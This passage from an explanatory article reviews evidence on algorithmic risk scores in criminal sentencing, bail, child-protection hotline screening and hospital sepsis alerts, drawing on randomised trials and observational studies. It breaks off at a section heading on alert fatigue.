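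It seems more likely that judges had another aim, to be lenient with young defendants. Courts have long done this because young people are more impulsive and bear less blame, but a risk score counts youth against the defendant. Stevenson and Doleac found that older defendants were 15 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than under-23s with the same guideline sentence. Judges partly offset this, as they were 6 to 7 points more likely to divert an under-23 than an older defendant with the same score, whether or not the box was ticked.

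Some of what looks like poor prediction by judges may therefore be disagreement about what a sentence is for. Judges' reluctance to act on one of a risk tool's best predictors also limits what any such tool can achieve at sentencing.

The same discretion that let judges spare the young also led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which are much harder to defend. Statewide, there was no clear evidence that the tool widened the racial gap, though the data were compatible with an increase of up to about 12% in Black defendants' relative sentence length. In the courts that responded most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by roughly 17% relative to white defendants'. Part of this increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and part from judges who were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores.

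### If judges had followed the tool

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the tool. They had to choose whether "diversion" meant no time behind bars or a shorter jail term, and how to treat people above the threshold, whom the recommendation doesn't cover. The appendix gives four versions of the simulation.

| Sentence for people the tool recommends | Sentence for everyone else | Change in share incarcerated | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
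|---|---|---|---|
| None | Actual sentence | −19 | +12 |
| None instead of jail, 12 months' jail instead of prison | Actual sentence | −7 | +8 |
| None instead of jail, 12 months' jail instead of prison | Average for their score and guideline | +5 | +11 |
| None | Average for their score and guideline | −7 | +16 |

(Changes are in percentage points.)

In three of the four versions, the share of people sent to jail or prison falls, by up to 19 percentage points. That is a large benefit compared with Virginia's actual result, which was no reduction. The increase in the fourth version is probably an artifact of assuming that everyone with a high score gets the average sentence, which gives some time behind bars to people whom judges had given none.

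The tool raised incarceration of under-23s by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and strict adherence would have raised it by 8 to 16. How bad that larger gap looks depends on whether strict adherence would have put more young people behind bars or just reduced their incarceration by less, and the first and last versions differ on this. Under-23s made up about 27% of eligible defendants, so a rough calculation for the first version gives a fall of about 10 points for them and 22 for everyone else. In the last version, incarceration rises by about 4 points for under-23s and falls for older defendants.

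The effect on racial differences varied too much between versions of the simulation to say much about it. The simulation also leaves out crime, because estimating what imprisoned people would have done if free was too speculative. That omission could matter a lot, because jail reduced new charges among defendants near the threshold. Releasing many more people would probably have led to some extra offences, and a legislature would have to weigh these against the years of freedom.

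### A coin toss by case number in Dane County

Virginia's evidence comes from comparing groups before and after a change in policy, while in Dane County the tool was assigned to cases at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the Dane County trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, and believe it was the first to test a risk score with real judges' decisions in criminal courts.

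The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about criminal history plus the person's age. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return that costs nothing.

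A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them; otherwise the judge decided without it. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the numbers because only the clerk knew which ones were pending. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job, family and ties to the area.

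Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The analysed data cover 1,891 people from the first 12 months, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so these are interim results.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, which staff had calculated for both groups.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
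|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| | All cases | 943 | 948 |

The judge departed from the recommendation in 284 cases (30.1%) without the printout and in 232 (24.5%) with it. Chance would not easily produce a difference of 5.6 percentage points, so the printout had some influence.

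The judge was usually more lenient than the tool. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond in 57% of cases without the printout and 48% with it. Harsher departures were rarer, and fell from 15% to 11% with the printout.

As in Virginia, the tool changed who was treated leniently but not how many. The number of people who got each kind of bail was nearly the same in both groups, with 705 signature bonds in each, about three quarters of the cases.

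### Did the printout make decisions better?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if a person gets a signature bond and then misses court or commits a crime, or if a person gets cash bail but would have done neither on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the records don't show which cash bail decisions were unnecessary.

The randomisation gets round this by making the two groups alike, so the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in each. Suppose that share is 70 in every 100. If the judge gives signature bonds to 52 of those 70 without the printout and 51 with it, the number given unnecessary cash bail rises from 18 to 19. If the share is 65, the number rises from 13 to 14. The increase is one person either way, so researchers can measure the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how much of it there is.

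Applying this to the counts that Imai and colleagues published gives the following changes when the judge saw the printout.

| Outcome | Signature bonds that went wrong | Unnecessary cash bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

(Changes are in percentage points of all cases. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.)

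Errors rose for two outcomes and fell for the third, which is what one would expect from noise. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in errors for any outcome. The trial was small, so a real effect of a few points could have gone undetected.

Another reason for caution is that the same judge decided cases in both groups. The judge might have learned from the printouts what the tool tends to flag, then applied this to cases without one, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. Raji and Liu, whose ideas about judges' responses to repeated exposure came up earlier, use this trial as their case study. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evidence that earlier printouts did not affect later decisions, which makes the problem less likely.

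### What if the tool had decided alone?

No one in Dane County let the tool set bail, but the data provide a good deal of evidence about how it would have done. If the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the records show how the person behaved. They don't show how people would have behaved on a signature bond when the tool recommended one but the judge set cash bail, which happened in only 89 of the 943 cases without the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated results for the best and worst ways these people could have behaved, which gave a range instead of a single figure.

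Even allowing for this range, the tool alone would have imposed clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This is unsurprising, because it recommended cash bail in 344 of those 943 cases and the judge set it in 238. The pattern was strongest for non-white arrestees. The additional cash bail would not clearly have reduced the number of signature bonds followed by misconduct.

Whether the judge or the tool is better overall depends on how much each error matters. For missed court dates, the judge did clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as one missed date. For violent crime, the judge did better even if an unnecessary bail counts only 0.35 times as much as a violent offence. For someone who thinks a violent offence is ten times as bad as an unnecessary bail, the result is unclear. The tool was not clearly better at any weight the researchers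 tried, from 0.01 to 100.

They also looked for cases in which a judge would do well to follow the tool. These were rare and extreme, with fairly high scores on both scales and the violence flag. Showing the printout only in such cases would have reduced errors about new crime by about one percentage point. The researchers also tried the open language model Llama 3 on the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is an old model, so this is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

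### Ninety per cent of judges

Judges' overrides look much less sensible in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the US to adopt a pretrial risk tool. The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

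Their comparison holds the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, the algorithm releases the 700 with the lowest scores. The judge does worse if more of the people they released miss court or get arrested, so a judge isn't penalized just for being more lenient than the tool. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and no one observed how they would have behaved if released, so selective labels are again a problem. Defendants in this city come before different judges more or less by chance, and some judges release far more people than others. Angelova and colleagues used the results of the more lenient judges to estimate how the detained people would have behaved. This extrapolation needs stronger assumptions than a comparison between odd and even case numbers.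 The results held up under several methods of extrapolation.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar experience and politics, but the accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

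### How both results can hold

The number of judges may explain the difference between the two studies. In the trial Ben-Michael and colleagues describe, a single judge made the decisions in both arms, and one judge can't show what is typical, however well the trial is run. If that judge would have been among the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic city, the two studies agree.

The definitions of error differ too, which could matter just as much. The Dane County evaluation used the tool's own threshold, while Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate. An invented example shows how a tool can do worse than judges on the first test and better on the second. Of 100 people, 20 will miss court unless they have to post cash bail.

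| Who decides | Cash bail | Missed dates prevented | Unnecessary cash bail | Missed dates | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 40 | 14 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 23 |

If a tool ranked people slightly better than the judge did but its threshold was too strict, a study like Dane County's would favour the judge and one like Angelova's would favour the tool. The published results aren't enough to tell whether this happened in Dane County. If it did, the remedy is to raise the threshold, which is a policy choice and needs no new model.

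The mid-Atlantic city also had its own tool, and its law told bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Virginia's judges were sentencing, and could legitimately weigh blame and mercy, so a departure that raised reoffending wasn't necessarily a mistake. Some bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may also have had aims the law didn't recognise, although Angelova and colleagues found similar results for defendants of different races, ages and charges.

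All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the algorithm's advice, so their decisions can't show whether it helped. A judge who does worse than the algorithm might do even worse without it. Only the Dane County trial compares decisions made with and without an algorithm's advice, and it found no clear benefit.

The sensible rule on overrides depends on the judge making them. Banning overrides would improve the decisions of most of the mid-Atlantic judges but worsen those of the best. Courts could instead regularly show judges figures on how their own overrides turned out, though these figures would need the same care over selective labels.

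### Does a score change what people care about?

Virginia's judges partly offset the tool's harsher treatment of young defendants, but those under 23 still fared worse relative to older defendants after the state introduced it. Besides informing people about risk, a displayed score might lead them to give risk more weight and other aims less.

In online experiments for *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Participants were less accurate than the risk tool even when they could see its prediction, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the tool's. The tool also pushed their risk estimates up more for Black defendants and down more for white ones.

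Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 participants, distinguished how people estimated risk from how they acted on those estimates. In simulated decisions about pretrial release, seeing a score made participants respond more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived. This shift raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In simulated decisions about government loans, seeing a score made participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. So a tool can improve predictions and still move decisions away from a policy's aims, even if no one decided to change the policy.

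The participants were not officials, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. Trained judges may have firmer views about what matters, as the leniency towards young people in Virginia suggests. But Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment in which practising judges sentenced defendants in invented cases, and seeing a risk assessment widened the gap between their sentences for poorer and better-off defendants.

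People can also keep using a score after it has been overridden. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and the staff who evaluate a prisoner can change the risk level it produces. Prosecutors there have reportedly cited the original scores even after evaluation teams had lowered them. Correcting a score may therefore not stop the original from reaching someone who never met the prisoner.

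## Child-protection hotlines: three trials of a risk score

Several US child-protection agencies give their workers only a risk score, whereas courts tend to give judges a score and a recommendation. Three randomised trials have tested whether seeing the score changes what the workers decide or what happens to children.

US child-protection agencies receive about four million hotline reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year. They can't visit every family, so they screen some reports in, which means sending an investigator, and screen out the rest. An investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, and about 37% of American children go through at least one before adulthood. But failing to investigate can leave a child with someone who is hurting them. In California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had already been the subject of a report that the agency didn't investigate.

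*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how one large Colorado county handles reports to its child-protection hotline. Three quarters of reports come from people legally required to report, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes, and the team must decide unanimously. It screens in about 30% of reports. An investigator then visits the home and can recommend services or, in extreme cases, remove the child to foster care. Some of the other families get an offer of voluntary help or a visit from the police. The rest hear nothing and often never learn that anyone reported them.

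### What the score predicts

The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the estimated chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in Auckland, New Zealand, built the Colorado model from about 500,000 records of reported children. The estimated chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. In pairs of children where the agency later removed only one, the model gives that child the higher score about 76% of the time. The equivalent figure for Virginia's sentencing tool was 57.9%.

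Most of the model's predictive power comes from the family's past contact with the agency, and the model does not use the new allegation. A child with no history may therefore get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires to be investigated, while a long history may produce a high score even if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

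Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm. A child whose injuries nobody reports stays at home and counts as unharmed in the training data. A family the agency already watches may be more likely to lose a child than an equally troubled family it has had no contact with. If an agency has been too quick to remove children from poor families, the model will learn to predict more removals from poor families.

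The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, at first also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county's human services department (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that later versions dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

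The score does contain information about harm. In the Colorado trial, among children whose scores the teams never saw, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds researchers associate with maltreatment. But the score measures baseline risk, and another visit from a caseworker wouldn't necessarily help a child at high risk.

### Fewer injuries in Colorado

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned households to two groups, and teams could see the score for only one of them. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to use the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

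Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. These records are a better test than the agency's own because the agency's decisions don't determine what goes into them. The table gives hospital visits per 1,000 children, starting 30 days after the report. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Score hidden | Change when teams could see it | Relative change | p-value |
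|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 543 | −69 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | −34 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 | −16% | 0.59 |

(One visit can count in several rows.)

Injury admissions fell by 21%, though the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. Grimon and Mills (2025), an earlier version of the paper with the same number of children, reported a fall of 29%.

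The stronger evidence of a real effect is that visits of all six types fell. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children the agency removed during the trial and those it didn't. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. The researchers had named the six types of visit before the trial, but not how they would combine them or the test of extreme values, so both results are a little less convincing.

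A temporary fault stopped teams from seeing the score for 11% of the children in the group with access when they tried to look it up. Those children fared about as well as the ones whose scores were hidden by design, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

### How a score can help when nobody follows it

The overall rate of investigation didn't change. More surprisingly, teams with the score were about as likely as teams without it to investigate children at every score, including the highest. Anyone who checked only whether workers complied with the score would have concluded that the tool had failed.

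An invented example shows how the score could still have helped. Suppose 500 children have high scores, 80 of them are in danger, and the teams have time to visit 150 of the 500. They reach 32 of the children in danger without the score and 48 with it. The investigation rate among high scorers is 30% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

Among children whom teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams could see the score (p of about 0.07). No investigator visited these children after that first report in either group, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who could safely be left alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams could see the score, compared with 6% when teams couldn't, although the investigators weren't routinely told the score.

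Grimon and Mills propose that the score saved teams mental effort. Without it, a team has to piece together years of old reports about several children and adults. The score condenses that history into a number, which may leave the team more attention for the new allegation. For example, two families might both have a score of 17. In one, the agency has looked into the same complaint about a dirty kitchen four times. In the other, a new adult has just moved in and a child has a bruise. A team that has dealt with the history quickly has more time to notice this difference, which the score doesn't show.

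To test this, Grimon and Mills used a language model to sort the teams' discussion notes into 131 topics, then checked whether the topics could be used to predict which teams had access to the score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the difference between the groups was very unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate word count, teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time (p = 0.039).

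The second count is limited evidence because its word list includes "prior", "previous" and "last" as well as "new", "current" and "now". An increase could mean that teams talked more about the present, as the explanation requires, or more about the past.

The kinds of cases that improved are better evidence that the score freed up attention. Almost all the reduction in harm occurred in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", or where the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The score made no difference in the roughly half of cases whose notes showed no sign of uncertainty, as one would expect if easy cases don't need much attention. However, children in the difficult cases also came to more harm to begin with, so there was more to reduce.

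Workers may also have considered whether another visit would change anything. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, would have led teams to think harder about the family's history.

The teams would probably not have done much better by following the score. When they had no access to it, the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out later came to harm that averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. When they had access, the average for such children was only 0.1. The teams with access had apparently found most of the high scorers who needed a visit, so forcing them to visit the rest would have used many investigations for little gain.

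Grimon and Mills also simulated an agency that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this simulated agency did no better than the teams that had the score, unless investigations do an implausibly large amount of good. It would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the score did.

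### How far the Colorado result goes

The trial included only 170 Black children, under 4% of the total. When teams couldn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores. The two rates were close when teams could see the score, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by about 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

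The earlier version of the paper also reported that the score halved the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in how their software tested these reductions. The estimated reductions are still about that large, but with the error corrected, they can't be distinguished from chance.

The county is 92% white and richer than the national average, and the trial took place during the pandemic. The hospital data ended in June 2022, so children who entered the trial late had only a few months to show any benefit. Hospital visits also depend on an adult bringing the child in, so injuries would have seemed to fall if the score had made parents warier of hospitals. But the total number of hospital visits didn't change significantly, which is evidence against this explanation.

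The result is encouraging, and the tool was cheap, at about $280,000 over the first two years. But this is only one trial, and with a slightly different set of children, its main findings might not have been statistically significant by the usual standards.

### More foster care in Northampton County

A second trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, found nearly the opposite pattern of decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. The score went to supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors had it, the children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more of them went into foster care, while little changed for the others. Fewer children were reported again, and the trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

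So in Northampton the agency's actions did move in the direction of the score. Baron told StateScoop for *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that the score predicts removal. If high scores also lead to more removals, the predictions partly cause the outcomes they predict, as in the radiotherapy example.

Baron sees the fall in later reports as a sign that children were safer. That may well be true, but a report shows only that someone suspected harm and called. Placing more children in foster care could by itself reduce the number of reports. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk children would be reported again if they all stayed at home. The score leads the agency to place ten of them in foster care, where only one child in ten is reported again. The expected number reported again falls from 40 to 37, although the 90 still at home are no safer.

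The number of calls about a family also depends on who sees it. A family that receives services meets more professionals who might report it, which could hide a real improvement. A family that has come to fear the agency might keep a child away from school or the doctor, which could reduce calls even if nothing has improved. In Colorado, injury admissions fell by 21%, but repeat reports fell by only about 5%, a drop that could easily be chance. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from educators rose by 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, but Grimon and Mills note that police reports are more often substantiated, and conclude that the total is a noisy measure of children's welfare.

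Fewer reports would have some value in themselves, because each report can lead to another investigation. Hospital records would be a better measure of whether children in Northampton came to less harm, since a child with a broken arm needs treatment whether they live with their parents or a foster family.

It is also unclear whether the additional foster placements were good for the children. Removal ends serious abuse for some, but the disruption may be worse for others than what they were removed from.

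### Douglas County: a score shown after the discussion

The third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, tested a similar tool from the same developers and found little effect. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that workers with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became a little shorter, but that the trial couldn't have detected effects on children. The pandemic disrupted the trial. The score was also randomly assigned to teams on particular days, so a family reported twice could be in one group the first time and the other group the second, which made the groups harder to compare.

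Unlike the others, this trial produced a record of what workers said. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 filmed meetings covering 207 referrals, some with a score and some without. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral.

When the score matched their view, workers took it as confirmation and moved on. They did not find scores in the middle of the range useful. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score the agency later removed from their homes, which could have made a 12 more meaningful, but the teams discussed only the score.

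When the score contradicted workers' judgment, they usually explained it away. They said it gave too much weight to old history or alcohol, or couldn't reflect what they knew about the family. These explanations were often reasonable, because the model doesn't use the current report. Some were mistaken. For example, workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model didn't use them.

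Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had screened out an allegation of physical abuse because the evidence was unclear. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered the child's unexplained cuts. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed investigating both together.

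The figure of two changes in 207 referrals understates the score's influence, because many of the teams never saw a score. Filming also began soon after the tool arrived, and some workers admitted they hadn't read the training materials. Even so, the transcripts show little sign of the benefit that Grimon and Mills describe.

The timing of the score may explain part of the difference. In the other Colorado county, a worker read the allegation aloud, somebody looked up the score, and then the team deliberated. In Douglas County, teams were told to look at the score only after they had reached an initial view. By then it could no longer save them work in going through the history or guide their discussion. They could only compare it with a conclusion they had already reached, and people are good at defending their conclusions. Showing the score late is a sensible precaution against automation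 bias, but it may also remove most of the benefit. A trial could test this by randomly varying when teams see the score.

A larger study from another western county also found small effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical quirk that let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report slightly fewer investigations of low-risk children and a shift towards a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects faded over time, as they did in Kentucky and Virginia. The comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial because the researchers had no exact record of which earlier meetings took place in the morning. Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool.

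### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

Workers' confidence in their own judgement limited the damage from a software fault in Allegheny County, though it may have led workers in Douglas County to miss some useful warnings. Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Unlike the Colorado tools, it came with a recommendation. If a child's predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

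The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some inputs, often by recording a zero where there should have been a history. Most of the scores were close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers notice a wrong score, which nobody could ethically have done by experiment. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

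The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score called for an investigation by default, so workers hadn't simply ignored the tool.

Workers were also more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. They screened out 34% of all the cases that the tool marked for investigation by default, and 43% of those it marked by mistake. They did even better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited, they opened a case for services in more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the range.

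Here "wrong" means different from what the model should have calculated. The study doesn't show that workers can tell when a correctly calculated score is a poor guide to a particular child, which is harder. The workers are also hard to compare with the mid-Atlantic judges whose overrides mostly made things worse, because Angelova and colleagues checked those overrides against how defendants behaved.

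It helped that the workers could look up the original records, which were correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who learn the job with the score in front of them will be as good at noticing when it is wrong. They also suspect that displaying the score's inputs could have either helped workers spot the false zeros or led them to trust the summary and stop checking the records.

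### Disability, poverty and race

Families seldom know what their score was or whether it affected the decision. Andrew Hackney and his wife, who have disabilities, lost custody of their baby daughter in the Pittsburgh area after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the couple and their lawyer believed the Allegheny tool may have flagged them as dangerous because of their disabilities. The baby's condition might have led to an investigation whatever the score, but the parents had no way to check whether the score played a part. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes the discrimination complaint their lawyer filed with the US Justice Department, and similar complaints involving mental health conditions and addiction for two other local families.

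Critics object most to the source of the data. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that a record of using the county's mental health and other behavioural services could add up to three points to a child's score, according to an AP story carried by ABC 17 News. Three points could raise a score from 15 to 18, where investigation became the default. A parent who pays for private therapy would usually leave no such record. The tool may therefore penalise people for being poor enough to need public services, and parents who know this might avoid help.

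The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, summarises two more of their objections. A child's score can rise because of other people connected to the case, and there is no way to amend past data, so a parent who recovered from an addiction years ago can't remove it from the calculation.

The developers reply that their work is transparent and their models public, AP reported, but this is only partly true of the Colorado tool. The list of several hundred possible inputs is public, but under an agreement with the county, the developers don't disclose which ones the model uses. The model excludes race, ethnicity and disability, but the score can still reflect them because other inputs, such as past contact with the agency, can be related to all three.

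Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's human services department, told StateScoop that the data contain biases, but that workers make less biased decisions with the tool than they would by gut feeling. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides evidence for her view on race. It studied Allegheny, where over half of reports involve a Black child. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

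Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and the study compares periods before and after its introduction, so it is less conclusive than a randomised trial. Investigating more white families can also narrow the gap, but that doesn't help any Black family. De-Arteaga and colleagues found slightly fewer investigations of Black children and slightly more of white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report fewer mistakes for both groups, but they judge mistakes by whether the agency later removed the child, so their result has the same stand-in problem.

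The evidence on poverty is less favourable. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from more than one million investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, it found narrower racial gaps, no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments, and possibly more interventions in low-income families. Most agencies in the study used their tools after deciding to investigate, so the results may not apply to hotlines. No comparable study has tested the claim about disability.

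In 2023, the Justice Department was investigating whether Allegheny's use of the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. It doesn't appear to have announced a result. Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022. The federal government has since begun to promote such tools. In May, the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) invited states, territories and tribes to apply for grants. By August, OFA Peer TA (2026), a federal site for welfare agencies, listed ten places in connection with the programme, including Texas, Ohio, New Jersey and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. If these agencies randomly choose which households' scores their workers can see, and link the children to hospital records, they could find out whether the Colorado result holds elsewhere.

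## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and it can become fatal within hours. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. Hospital sepsis alerts interrupt staff who are busy with other patients, whereas the child-protection teams could look up a score when they met to discuss a family.

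Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, which help more the earlier they are given. When a patient's blood pressure has collapsed, giving effective antibiotics within an hour improves the chance of leaving hospital alive. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, because its signs, such as a fast pulse and a fever, have many other causes.

A prediction model recalculates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes or so from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. When the score crosses the hospital's threshold, an alert appears on a screen or a pager. Typically a nurse checks the patient and decides whether to call a doctor. The doctor may order blood cultures, which look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which can rise when organs are short of oxygen. If the doctor suspects sepsis, they order antibiotics, which a pharmacist may have to prepare before a nurse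 can give them. The alert can save time only if someone reads it promptly and the doctor hasn't already ordered the antibiotics.

### What Epic's first model caught and missed

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, and few outsiders had checked it.

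In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from clinical criteria and diagnosis codes, and counted an alert whenever the model's score reached 6.

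| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the alerts were right (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. That figure understates the work because it counts each stay once and treats an alert as right even if sepsis developed days later. According to Healthcare Innovation, staff who rechecked patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have had to make 109 checks per case.

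Most of the 843 patients got antibiotics on time anyway. An alert could most plausibly have helped the 183 who did not. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts.

Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, which means that when one patient had sepsis and another didn't, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was slightly higher than that of Virginia's sentencing tool and lower than that of Colorado's child-protection model.

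Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

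### Alert fatigue and Epic's reply

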